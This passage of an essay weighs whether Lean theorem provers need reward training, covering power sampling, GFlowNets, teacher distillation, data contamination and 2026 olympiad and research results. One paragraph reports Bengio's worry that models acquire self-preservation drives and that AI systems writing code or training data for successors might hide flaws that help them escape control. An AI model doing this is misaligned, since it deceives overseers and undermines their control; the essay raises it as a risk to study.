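Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models. It did better than GRPO on HumanEval, a programming test, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics. The 60-point lead in the last row is weak evidence for power sampling, because that GRPO run scored below its base model. Most of the improvement on MATH500 comes from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. With several attempts per problem, power sampling also kept the base model's coverage, which GRPO lost.

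Later tests were less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with reward-trained versions of three base models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training. Their baseline already used a low temperature, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's results. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did no better overall than *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%.

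Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solution, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever their top choices differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% alone. When they kept that opening but used the base model's top choice at the later points of disagreement, they recovered only about half the gain. So reward training had changed which token the model preferred at a few important points, and making the base model more confident in its existing preferences could not reproduce that change.

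Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that existing samplers reach the sharpened distribution. In one variant that runs 64 candidate answers in parallel, the final candidates shared only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler search that keeps the candidates most likely under the base model reproduced most of the benefit. Training models to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully produced noisy gains, and only for some models and tasks. Faster samplers, such as the one in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which cuts the delay more than tenfold, don't resolve this doubt.

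None of these papers tests power sampling in Lean, and there is reason to expect it to help less there, because sharpening favours proof attempts to which the model already assigns high probability, whether or not they are valid. In the earlier example of valid proofs A and B, the effect of raising probabilities to the fourth power depends on how the model spreads probability across invalid proofs.

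| | All invalid proofs | Valid proof A | Valid proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Sharpened, if the model has one favourite mistake | 99.99% | 0.006% | below 0.0001% |
| Sharpened, if it has 90 equally likely mistakes | 2.1% | 97.5% | 0.4% |

Sharpening works well when errors are scattered and the best proof is the model's most likely output. It fails badly when the most likely output is an error. In both cases it suppresses rarer valid proofs, which sampling in proportion would keep.

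When a checker is available, the extra computation is also better used for more ordinary attempts. With the computation needed for one power sample, a prover could make about nine ordinary attempts and use Lean to find a valid proof among them. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of the nine will succeed 61% of the time, so power sampling would have to raise the success rate from 10% to 61% to match that. Power sampling is better suited to subjects where nobody can check the answer.

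### Is matching a reward still reward training?

GFlowNets appeal to Bengio's side because they seem to replace a goal with a distribution, but the researchers who use them largely agree with sceptics that they are reinforcement learning under another name. Hu and colleagues call them "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning algorithms" and note that, for text, their version of the loss is equivalent to one already known from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning. This maximizes the average reward plus the entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. With $\log R$ as the reward, the best model has $\pi = R/Z$, which is the GFlowNet's target. If $R$ is the original model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, the objective is the usual reward with a KL penalty, divided by $\beta$. The training steps also match. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a model trains on its own attempts,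 the trajectory-balance loss changes the model in the same average direction as minimizing the KL divergence between the model and $R/Z$.

The equivalence holds only for penalized reward training, though. Without the penalty, a model that ends up producing only one valid proof still gets a perfect score. So matching a reward does differ from maximizing one, but the difference comes from the objective and doesn't require a GFlowNet.

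The Lean results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty can give a developer most of the variety of distribution matching, though it loses a similar amount of accuracy. Adding a strong penalty to GRPO raised its pass@256 from 81.0% to 87.0%, within three theorems of the best distribution-matching run, but lowered its pass@1 from 70.0% to 60.7%.

The other half of the objection is that a GFlowNet learns from rewards on its own attempts, which is suspect under LawZero's rules. This is true in the experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues, who all let a model write answers, graded them and changed the model according to the grades. If methods are classified by what the checker's verdict can change, these belong with online reinforcement learning.

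But the trajectory-balance loss doesn't require this. A developer could collect a fixed set of attempts from people, simple programs or an untrained model, record Lean's verdict on each, and fit the model to them all in one run. The verdicts would then serve as data, and no attempt by the model would influence what it learned next. However, a fixed collection contains few valid proofs of hard theorems, and a model trained with this loss can learn little about proofs that nobody has found. The version of Proof Flow with stored attempts partly follows this approach, but apart from the human proofs, its store held attempts that the model had written earlier in training.

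## Supervised provers with reward-trained teachers

A model trained to predict a fixed set of proof attempts never has its own attempts graded during training. But if a reward-trained prover wrote that set, the model can score well just by imitating that prover. Its score is then poor evidence of what prediction could achieve without any reward training.

To see why, let $\pi_T(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes proof $y$. Training a student on the teacher's output minimizes

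$$-\sum_y \pi_T(y)\,\log \pi(y),$$

which is lowest when $\pi = \pi_T$. A perfect student therefore succeeds exactly as often as its teacher. If the developers keep only the proofs that Lean accepts, a perfect student does even better, because it imitates only the teacher's successes.

Suppose a base model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and reward training raises that to one in two. A second copy of the base model might then succeed almost half the time after being trained only to predict the reward-trained model's accepted proofs, but those proofs exist only because of the reward. The benefit can persist even when the model gets many attempts at each problem, since Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike ordinary reward training, can widen the range of problems a model solves.

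### Four provers and their teachers

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on two kinds of text. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) first collected plain Lean proofs by expert iteration. They then used DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to help create examples that also contained the reasoning behind a proof. V3 described an approach to proving a theorem and wrote a Lean outline with the proofs of its lemmas left blank. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove the lemmas. They kept theorems that the small prover couldn't prove on its own but for which it could prove every lemma, and attached V3's reasoning to the assembled proof.

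This produced only hundreds of examples, but the new prover learned its way of reasoning from them. DeepSeek had trained V3 with reinforcement learning and on reasoning from its reward-trained R1 models, so V3 was not a pure predictor either. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned V3's base model on both kinds of text and then applied GRPO. Early in this stage they penalized proofs that left out lemmas the model had planned in its reasoning. The finished prover solved 82.4% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 samples, a result of imitating V3, expert iteration and online reinforcement learning together.

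The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is further from pure prediction. Ren and colleagues trained it on proofs the large model wrote during reward training, along with plain proofs from expert iteration, and then put it through the same reward training.

Kimina-Prover's distilled version is the clearest case of a student nearly matching its teacher. The reward-trained teacher, with 72 billion parameters, solves 52.9% of miniF2F's test problems with one attempt per problem, and the 7-billion-parameter student solves 52.5%. The supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which is the same size as the student, needed about 3,200 samples per problem to reach a similar score. The teacher may not explain the whole difference, because the student also reasons at length in its attempts and started from a different base model than DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. But a reader would learn very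 little about supervised training by comparing these two supervised models' scores.

Kimina-Prover also learned from teacher models. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers collected finished Lean proofs and their ordinary-language versions, then had general-purpose reasoning models write the thinking that might have led from one to the other.

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a reward-trained prover, although the developers of its predecessor said they trained that model without reinforcement learning. Kripner and Straka list Goedel-Prover-V2 among systems that used reinforcement learning to refine a language model's reasoning. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes training data that combines long reasoning with corrections made after Lean's error messages, and also includes new problems of increasing difficulty. Models almost certainly wrote most of this training text, because libraries such as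 Mathlib contain finished proofs, not the failed drafts and thinking that preceded them.

The 32-billion-parameter version solves 88.1% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 samples, or 90.4% when it can correct its errors, according to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025). The 8-billion-parameter version beats a DeepSeek prover 80 times its size. This is good evidence that a small model can become a strong prover, but scores for finished models don't show how much imitation and reward each contributed.

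Leanstral 1.5 is more recent and works as a coding agent. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes three training stages: mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on selected text), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, add that mid-training used 6.5 billion tokens of Lean, and that recordings of a coding agent working in Lean supplied half of the tokens the model learned to predict in fine-tuning. Neither account names the recorded agent, but the technical report on Leanstral's training that Mistral AI promised in March 2026 could identify it.

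The amount of Lean text used to train Leanstral also suggests that models wrote much of it. Kripner and Straka collected 64 million tokens of Lean code from public GitHub repositories, about a hundredth of what Mistral used. Public Lean code has grown since the list of repositories they used came out, and developers often repeat good data several times, but these probably don't explain the whole difference.

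With eight attempts per problem, Leanstral 1.5 solved 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt was limited to 50,000 tokens, and 587 when the limit was 4 million. Much of its strength therefore comes from working productively for a very long time. Fine-tuning trained it on recordings of that kind of work, and the reward stage then trained it through practice. Mistral AI's before-and-after figures don't separate the effects of the two stages, because they compare Leanstral 1.5 with the previous Leanstral. For example, on a test built from real changes to a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the newer version scored 28.9% with one attempt and the older one 21.9%.

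Jana and colleagues fine-tuned Leanstral 1.5 to translate written mathematics into Lean, using 23,507 pairs of English and Lean text. A stronger model wrote the Lean side of 4,750 pairs, or 20%. The other 80% use Lean code from Mathlib and a similar library for computer science, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the English side, and a reward-trained judge decided whether the two sides matched. An audit of only who wrote the Lean side would miss both contributions.

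### General models in a Lean loop

Some systems reach high scores without training a model. Delta Prover has a general-purpose language model split a theorem into parts and revise its Lean code after each error. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, tools for searching Mathlib and inspecting proof states. Hilbert is a mixed case because it pairs a general reasoning model with a specialized Lean prover that other developers trained.

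These systems support Bengio's position only if the frozen model has never had reward training, even though nobody updates it on the results of Lean's proof checks while the system runs. Developers now train language models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to shape their answers, as Rob Wiblin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Much of that second stage rewards correct solutions in mathematics and programming, the skills a Lean loop needs most.

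Jana and colleagues measured how much a surrounding program can add. They tested systems on 771 theorems, each with an English proof to translate into Lean, and allowed four attempts. To succeed, a system had to produce a complete proof of a statement that two AI judges considered faithful.

| Coding agent | Alone | With Numina-Lean-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5 | 41.9% | 72.5% |
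| Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.1% | 44.5% |

The program added 30.6 points to one agent and 10.4 to the other without changing either model's weights, so training can't explain these gains. But the program's value depends heavily on the agent that uses it, and both agents run on models that had reward training.

Leanstral's results on the same theorems show a similar division. With a basic loop, the model proved 15.7% of them. An automated search for a better loop raised this to 22.6% with the same weights, and further training, including more reinforcement learning, raised it to 36.7% while the search for better loops continued. The model had already received reward training inside a version of the basic loop, so the 15.7% reflects that training and the loop as well as prediction.

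A more informative test would put a base model with no reward training into the same loop. It would probably do badly at first, because it might not follow instructions or use the tools correctly. Developers could teach it to do both with recordings of people working in Lean. Recordings of Claude Code would be much cheaper, but the model would then be learning from a reward-trained teacher again.

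### When the base model has already had a teacher

So far, the base model has served as the baseline for measuring what reward training adds. That works only if its pretraining text contains no output from reward-trained models. People now post such output on websites, in code repositories and in datasets, so it ends up in pretraining text.

Even a small amount of imitation of a reward-trained model can matter a great deal when evaluators sample many times. Suppose a base model usually tries an approach to a theorem that never works, but in a small share of attempts it imitates a reward-trained model's reasoning from its training data, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time.

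| Share of attempts that imitate the reward-trained model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.006% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 14.2% | 45.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 78.6% | 99.8% |

The model in the last row almost always fails with one attempt and almost always succeeds with 1,024. An evaluator who then applied reward training would find that it only made existing solutions more likely, and might conclude that prediction had discovered them, when they actually came from an earlier round of reward training on another model. High scores at large $k$ are therefore convincing evidence for prediction only if somebody can inspect the training data. This doesn't show that the base models tested by Yue and colleagues were trained on such text.

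Outsiders usually can't check whether a base model was pretrained on text by reward-trained models, because the company that built it doesn't disclose the data. Kripner and Straka point out that several open provers start from Qwen2.5 models, whose undisclosed pretraining data outsiders can't audit for leaked benchmark problems either.

Some developers add such text on purpose. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training collection of about 39 billion tokens, with over a million recordings of AI agents writing software, searching and using tools in programs that include Codex and Claude Code. A model learns few Lean proofs from these recordings, but it does learn to run a tool, read the error and try again, which is most of what a modern prover does apart from coming up with ideas. A model can therefore learn to behave like an agent before what its developers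 call reinforcement learning begins. Other developers train small base models from the start to match a larger model's predictions.

Machine-found proofs also spread through shared datasets. *Reap* (2026) describes a prover with 1.7 billion parameters whose continued pretraining uses a mixture of Mathlib and several public collections, including data from the first DeepSeek-Prover. That data contains proofs that a model found and Lean accepted. The prover's own reward training comes two stages later, so comparing scores before and after that training would count the DeepSeek proofs as part of the supervised baseline. The problem will probably grow, since *AXLE* (2026) calls reinforcement learning over formal proofs a central paradigm for training Lean provers, and those provers now write much of the new Lean code that later models will train on.

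### Does it matter who wrote the proofs?

A supervised prover's reliance on a reward-trained teacher mostly doesn't matter to someone who only wants theorems proved cheaply. Once the teacher's proofs exist, anyone can train on them without paying for the teacher again. If a hundred groups reuse the proofs, each group's equal share of the teacher's training cost is 1%. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on who found it, and Lean can recheck it with little compute. On this view, learning from a teacher's proofs is no more objectionable than a student learning theorems from a textbook.

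This is a good argument about the resources needed to use an existing prover. It is weaker as a forecast, because students will need new proofs to imitate as the theorems get harder, even though a student of Kimina-Prover can match its teacher on high-school problems. If every new batch of proofs comes from a new reward-trained teacher, the field still depends on reward training, even if most provers in use are never trained that way.

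Bengio's claim that developers don't need reinforcement learning depends on whether they can train strong provers by prediction from human data alone. A distilled prover can't support the claim, because it gets its ability from a reward-trained model. If human data is enough, a policy of avoiding reward training would have little effect on progress. But if the best predictive provers all learn from reward-trained teachers, progress might slow as soon as those teachers stopped improving.

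The student could also learn more than mathematical skill from the teacher's text. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that imitation and reinforcement learning both give a model implicit goals, and that models pick up a drive for self-preservation from human writing. If so, a student that imitates an agent's reasoning could also pick up the agent's habits, including any that came from reward training. Bengio also worries that AI systems that write code for their successors might hide flaws in it that help those successors escape control. An AI system that writes training data could hide something there too.

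In mathematics, developers can reduce this risk by keeping only the Lean proofs and deleting the reasoning around them, which nobody reliably checks. The teacher could still influence the student through its choice among valid proofs, but far less than through free text. However, deleting the reasoning would probably make the student much weaker, since students of Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-V3 seem to get much of their strength from it.

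LawZero faces the same question about its own Predictor. Bengio said the Predictor would use the same raw data that developers use now, so it would include text written by reward-trained models. LawZero would label such text as claims, so the Predictor would learn to explain why a chatbot wrote a sentence rather than to write like the chatbot. If the labels work as intended, the Predictor can learn from a reward-trained model's proofs without adopting that model's goals. LawZero still couldn't cite the resulting system as proof that capable AI doesn't need reward training.

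### What a clean comparison would need

A fair test would start with text from before reward-trained models were in wide use, for example before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mathlib finished moving to Lean 4 only in 2023, so its proofs would need a later cut-off and a check of who contributed them. Some evidence suggests that leaving out machine-written text needn't weaken a model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), real web text gave better results than synthetic or mixed text for one part of a mid-training mixture. "Real" there means that the dataset's makers didn't generate the text, so it could still include web pages that quote a chatbot.

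The audit would also have to cover every model that handles the data, including those that translate problems, clean up web pages or rate quality. Developers could then train four versions of one prover from the same starting weights.

| Version | Proofs the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Human | Human Lean proofs and theorems that a simple program derives from Lean's rules |
| Filtered once | The same, plus accepted proofs by a frozen copy of the human version |
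| Reward-trained | The same as the human version, plus its own accepted proofs, collected and learned in many rounds |
| Student | The same as the human version, plus accepted proofs by the reward-trained version |

The human version and the student both learn only by prediction, so the difference between their scores would measure how much a reward-trained teacher contributes. Current published scores don't separate that contribution from other factors. The difference between the scores of the reward-trained version and the version filtered once would measure the value of repeated feedback, as in the control run proposed for AlphaProof.

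Matching the practice problems is harder, because a predictive model can't learn a proof from a statement alone. The loop in Kripner and Straka's NanoProof used 96,967 competition problems in Lean. If each proof took a person an hour to write, the full set would take about 50 years of full-time work. Giving all four versions the published human solutions in ordinary language would take less work, and the human version would at least get the same mathematics as the others.

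All four versions should also use the same amount of computation. The total for the reward-trained version should include its failed attempts, and the student's should include its teacher's computation. The human version would have computation left over, which its developers could use for a larger model or a longer search. All four would then attempt new problems at several values of $k$, without internet access. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) runs its agents in an isolated sandbox for a similar reason, since an agent may have used a reference solution to write a proof that Lean accepts.

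The early experiments with GPT-f, by Polu and colleagues, and by Lample and colleagues come close to avoiding data written by reward-trained models, because they were finished before such text filled the web. However, they tested only small models.

NanoProof is a recent study whose model started from random weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text and 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib before the self-improvement loop began. Kripner and Straka published the data and code, and they plot the miniF2F score starting with the supervised model. After 45 hours in the loop, three separate runs averaged 51.3% on the validation problems, with 0.4 percentage points between the best and the worst.

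It still falls short of the full design. The web text comes from a dataset released in 2025, so it may include writing by reward-trained models. The loop, like AlphaProof's, also added competition problems and computation that the supervised model never had. Someone could fix both flaws with modest hardware, because the loop's training used one machine with eight GPUs, plus two more machines to run Lean. However, NanoProof is too weak for IMO or Putnam problems, so even without these flaws, a result at this scale might not hold for the problems that reward-trained provers are known for solving.

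## Olympiad and research-level results

By December 2026, AI systems had written Lean proofs of all six problems from that year's IMO and of the Riemann hypothesis. Training included reward for every leading system whose developers have described how they trained its model. No one has published a comparable result from a model trained only to predict. The gap between the two approaches is therefore very large, but the reward-trained systems also had far more money and computation.

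### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Lean's official timeline lists two medal-standard results from July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold, proving five of the six Olympiad problems in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached silver with four problems proved by the deadline, and it proved a fifth afterwards with more search.

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover with online reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof. The prover writes and proves lemmas before it attempts the theorem, and it keeps the proved lemmas for later attempts. At its largest search setting, it proposes thousands of conjectures about one problem and runs for days. Seed-Prover 1.5, released in December 2025, was trained with reinforcement learning while calling Lean and other tools. It solved 88% of PutnamBench and 33% of FATE-X, and it solved 11 of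 the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. Aristotle also learns from its own attempts, by retraining on its search traces.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without using Lean. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers describe using general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Google DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language, instead of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind had also trained Deep Think with reinforcement learning. So reward training can produce olympiad-level proofs without a proof checker to supply the reward.

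A year later, h1 proved all six problems in Lean, so the olympiad can no longer be used to rank the best systems. h1 used a general-purpose language model, a kind that developers now routinely train with reinforcement learning.

A prover that does well on olympiad problems won't necessarily do well on longer proofs. Jana and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 771 theorems, most of which they took from the Mizar library, choosing those with the longest proofs. Aristotle succeeded on 18.4% of the theorems, while Claude Code with the group's own prover as an added tool succeeded on 79.8%. Aristotle may have scored low partly because it wasn't built for translation.

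### Open problems

In February 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Seven months later, OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents worked on it, all running an unreleased model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution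 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI's researchers took part in the search by carrying ideas from one group of agents to another.

The next release involved much less help. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 families of related results, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American's report that nearly all of them came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The prompt called for a full solution even if the problem was open, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems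 are hard to solve even approximately.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. If the failures took as long as the successes, the model used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per family, counting the failures. A few results, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, needed more than the standard procedure.

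About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena. The post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

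In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean code is nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint announcement in which the two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the theorem's statement and its proof a day later.

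Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that he used an internal version of the model. Published accounts don't give the number of agents, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare this effort with the one on Navier–Stokes.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he isn't yet expert in some of them. The proof therefore shows what a strong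 model can do when an expert chooses the direction, unlike most of the October papers, in which the model worked alone.

### What the companies have disclosed about training

OpenAI has not described how it trained the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the October papers. It says only that the model is significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best released model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the three areas of research behind that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an internal model resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", but does not describe the training. ETV Bharat writes that these systems rely on reinforcement learning to generate Lean proofs, but gives no source.

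Anthropic has used reinforcement learning on Claude models for years, but it hasn't published an account of the version that Alpöge used. Both internal models very likely had reward training, but outsiders can't tell how much of it used Lean, how much used informal mathematics, and how much was unrelated to mathematics.

Lean seems to have played a smaller part in the discoveries than it does in AlphaProof, which runs Lean after every tactic. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that its model generated the arguments and that staff helped formalize them. More than half of the October papers have no Lean code. For those, the model had to judge its own arguments, and thezvi notes from the published summaries that much of its reasoning went into checking.

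The case for pairing a predictive model with a checker depends on Lean catching the model's errors, so that the model can be wrong most of the time. A model that finds a correct 40-page argument in a few hours without Lean makes few enough mistakes, or detects enough of them, to do without an exact checker. Nobody has shown that a purely predictive model can do this, though the October papers don't rule it out. Those papers are also poor evidence for using Lean's results in particular to reward a prover.

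### How large the gap is

No model without reward training has won an IMO medal or solved a research problem, so the comparison has to use older benchmarks. The base model of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 42.2% on miniF2F, which is probably the best Lean result for a model without reward training that is supported by good evidence, although its training text may have included some proofs written by other models.

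| Model | Training | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues' supervised model | Human and program-generated proofs | 35.3%, 64 searches |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | Prediction of text and code | 39.2%, 3,200 samples |
| The same | The same | 42.2%, 6,400 samples |
| Goedel-Prover with DPO, from the same base | Eight rounds of expert iteration, then DPO | 64.6%, 3,200 samples |
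| AlphaProof at its largest budget | Reward training, then test-time reinforcement learning | 99.6% of a corrected test set |

AlphaProof scored about 57 percentage points higher than the best purely predictive system, a difference of 140 of the 244 problems. This gap overstates the effect of reward, because AlphaProof also had far more practice problems and computation.

Goedel-Prover is a better comparison because it started from the same weights as the DeepSeek base model. With 3,200 samples per problem, it leads by 25.4 points. This is probably the closest measure of the gap at equal model size and search, but the lead still includes the benefit of Goedel-Prover's extra practice statements and of the reward-trained model that supplied its first proofs.

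More sampling could close some of this gap. Between 128 and 6,400 samples, the base model gained about 7.4 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, it would need about 7 million samples per problem to match Goedel-Prover's 64.6%, and about 400 billion to match AlphaProof. Generating 7 million samples would take a lot of compute but is imaginable for a single important theorem, while generating 400 billion is not. Both estimates are probably too low, because the remaining problems are harder than those the model has already solved.

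The published scores are further apart on harder problems. Several systems now have a full score on PutnamBench, while the provers in its original 2024 evaluation solved only one Lean problem between them. One of those provers was ReProver, which had learned only from human proofs in Mathlib. But ReProver is tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have tested a large predictive model on PutnamBench with thousands of attempts. The gap therefore appears to widen with difficulty, but the two benchmarks don't establish that it does.

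### Longer proofs

One argument that the gap should widen is that if a reward-trained model is slightly more reliable at each step, its advantage multiplies over a long proof. The table gives the average number of attempts each model would need if the reward-trained model got 99% of steps right and the predictive model 95%.

| Proof | Reward-trained model | Predictive model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
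| 20 steps, written in one piece | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 200 steps, written in one piece | 7.5 | About 28,500 | About 3,800 |
| 200 steps, as ten lemmas of 20 steps | 12 | 28 | 2.3 |

The last row counts attempts at single lemmas. Because Lean verifies each lemma separately, the ratio stays at 2.3 however many lemmas there are. If the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof consisted of 850,000 lemmas of 20 steps each, the predictive model would need about 2.4 million attempts and the reward-trained one about a million, which is a modest difference in compute.

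Proof length alone is a weak reason to expect a widening gap, unless the proof can't be divided into parts or the model can't find a way to divide it.

### Choosing lemmas

Lean helps much less with dividing a theorem into lemmas, because it can't check whether the lemmas are any easier to prove than the theorem. It would accept an outline of `flip_and` whose only lemma is `flip_and` under another name. A lemma may also be false or too hard for the prover, and often this becomes apparent only when the prover fails to prove it.

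Suppose a research proof depends on five such choices, and a predictive model gets each one right 10% of the time, while a reward-trained model does so 30% of the time. The predictive model needs 100,000 outlines on average to get all five right, and the reward-trained model about 410. If testing an outline takes 1,000 lemma attempts, the totals are 100 million and about 410,000 attempts. With ten choices, the ratio would rise from about 240 to about 59,000. The gap grows with the number of decisions that Lean can't check separately, and a research problem probably has more of these than an olympiad problem.

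It is an open question whether reward training improves those decisions by that much. It may help because practising on many problems shows which outlines fail, and published papers seldom mention failures. But a model that only predicts text may already choose lemmas well, since mathematics papers list useful lemmas in order. Very few people have written Lean tactics for research theorems, so such a model might be better at planning a proof than at carrying it out in Lean, where a checker can compensate for its weakness.

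The October papers show that at least one model can choose good lemmas for open problems without human guidance. They would be much more informative if OpenAI had run the same 4,000 problems through the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

### Building theory

Olympiad problems use concepts that Mathlib already defines. Jana and colleagues stress that research mathematics often uses concepts Mathlib lacks. The prover then has to build the missing theory first. Even stating a theorem can take a lot of code. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions.

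A 2026 post on Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science, uses the term *de Bruijn factor* for the length of a formal proof divided by that of the human one. Its writer suspects that this factor is very large in complexity theory, which would explain why people have formalized so little of it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The two 1995 papers that completed the original proof total 129 pages, so the formal proof has about 100,000 lines for each of their pages. Most of the formal proof is probably background theory that the papers could cite.

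The Fermat project gives some reason to doubt that reward-trained systems have their largest advantage here, even though nobody can imitate a theory that doesn't exist yet. The project took Claude eleven days and six billion tokens. Jana and colleagues cite an expert review that found the result strong at repairing individual proofs but poor in its definitions and in how its parts fit together. One would expect this pattern from rewards based on whether Lean accepts a proof, since a clumsy definition earns the same reward as a good one if the proof passes. The clumsy definition causes problems only later, when somebody tries to build on it.

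But poor definitions didn't stop Claude from finishing. A prover with enough computation can apparently work around them, so they may matter more for systems with smaller budgets. On ArXivLean, a set of 41 theorems from recent research papers, no model that Jana and colleagues mention proves more than eight (20%).

The argument that difficulty favours reward training is strongest when the difficulty lies in planning, weaker when it lies in the length of the proof, and weakest when it lies in building theory. Lean's verdict does not reward good theory building, but human-written libraries such as Mathlib contain good examples of it, and a model can learn from them by prediction.

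### Nobody has tried it at this scale

Defenders of prediction can reply that hardly anyone has funded their approach, while reward-trained provers have been well funded. Lample and colleagues trained their supervised model for 50 A100-days, which comes to $2,400 at a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour. OpenAI used at least several hundred times as much on the Navier–Stokes problem alone, not counting training. If a reward-trained prover had received $2,400 in 2022 and a predictive one several million dollars in 2026, the predictive one would very likely have performed better.

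This is a fair objection to treating the 57-point gap on miniF2F as a measure of what reward adds. It is a weaker reason to expect that spending more on prediction would close the gap. When Lample and colleagues let their frozen model keep searching, its results levelled off, while those of the model that kept training did not. Developers also had reason to spend more on reward training, because it kept improving their provers, while the supply of human proofs for training by prediction soon ran out.

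The shortage of matched proofs in English and Lean is more serious for research than for olympiads. Jana and colleagues write that such pairs barely exist at the research level, and the two collections they name for evaluation contain 178 and 41 items. A larger budget could pay people to write more proofs. It could also pay for a much larger predictive model trained on informal papers, with Lean used only to check its translations.

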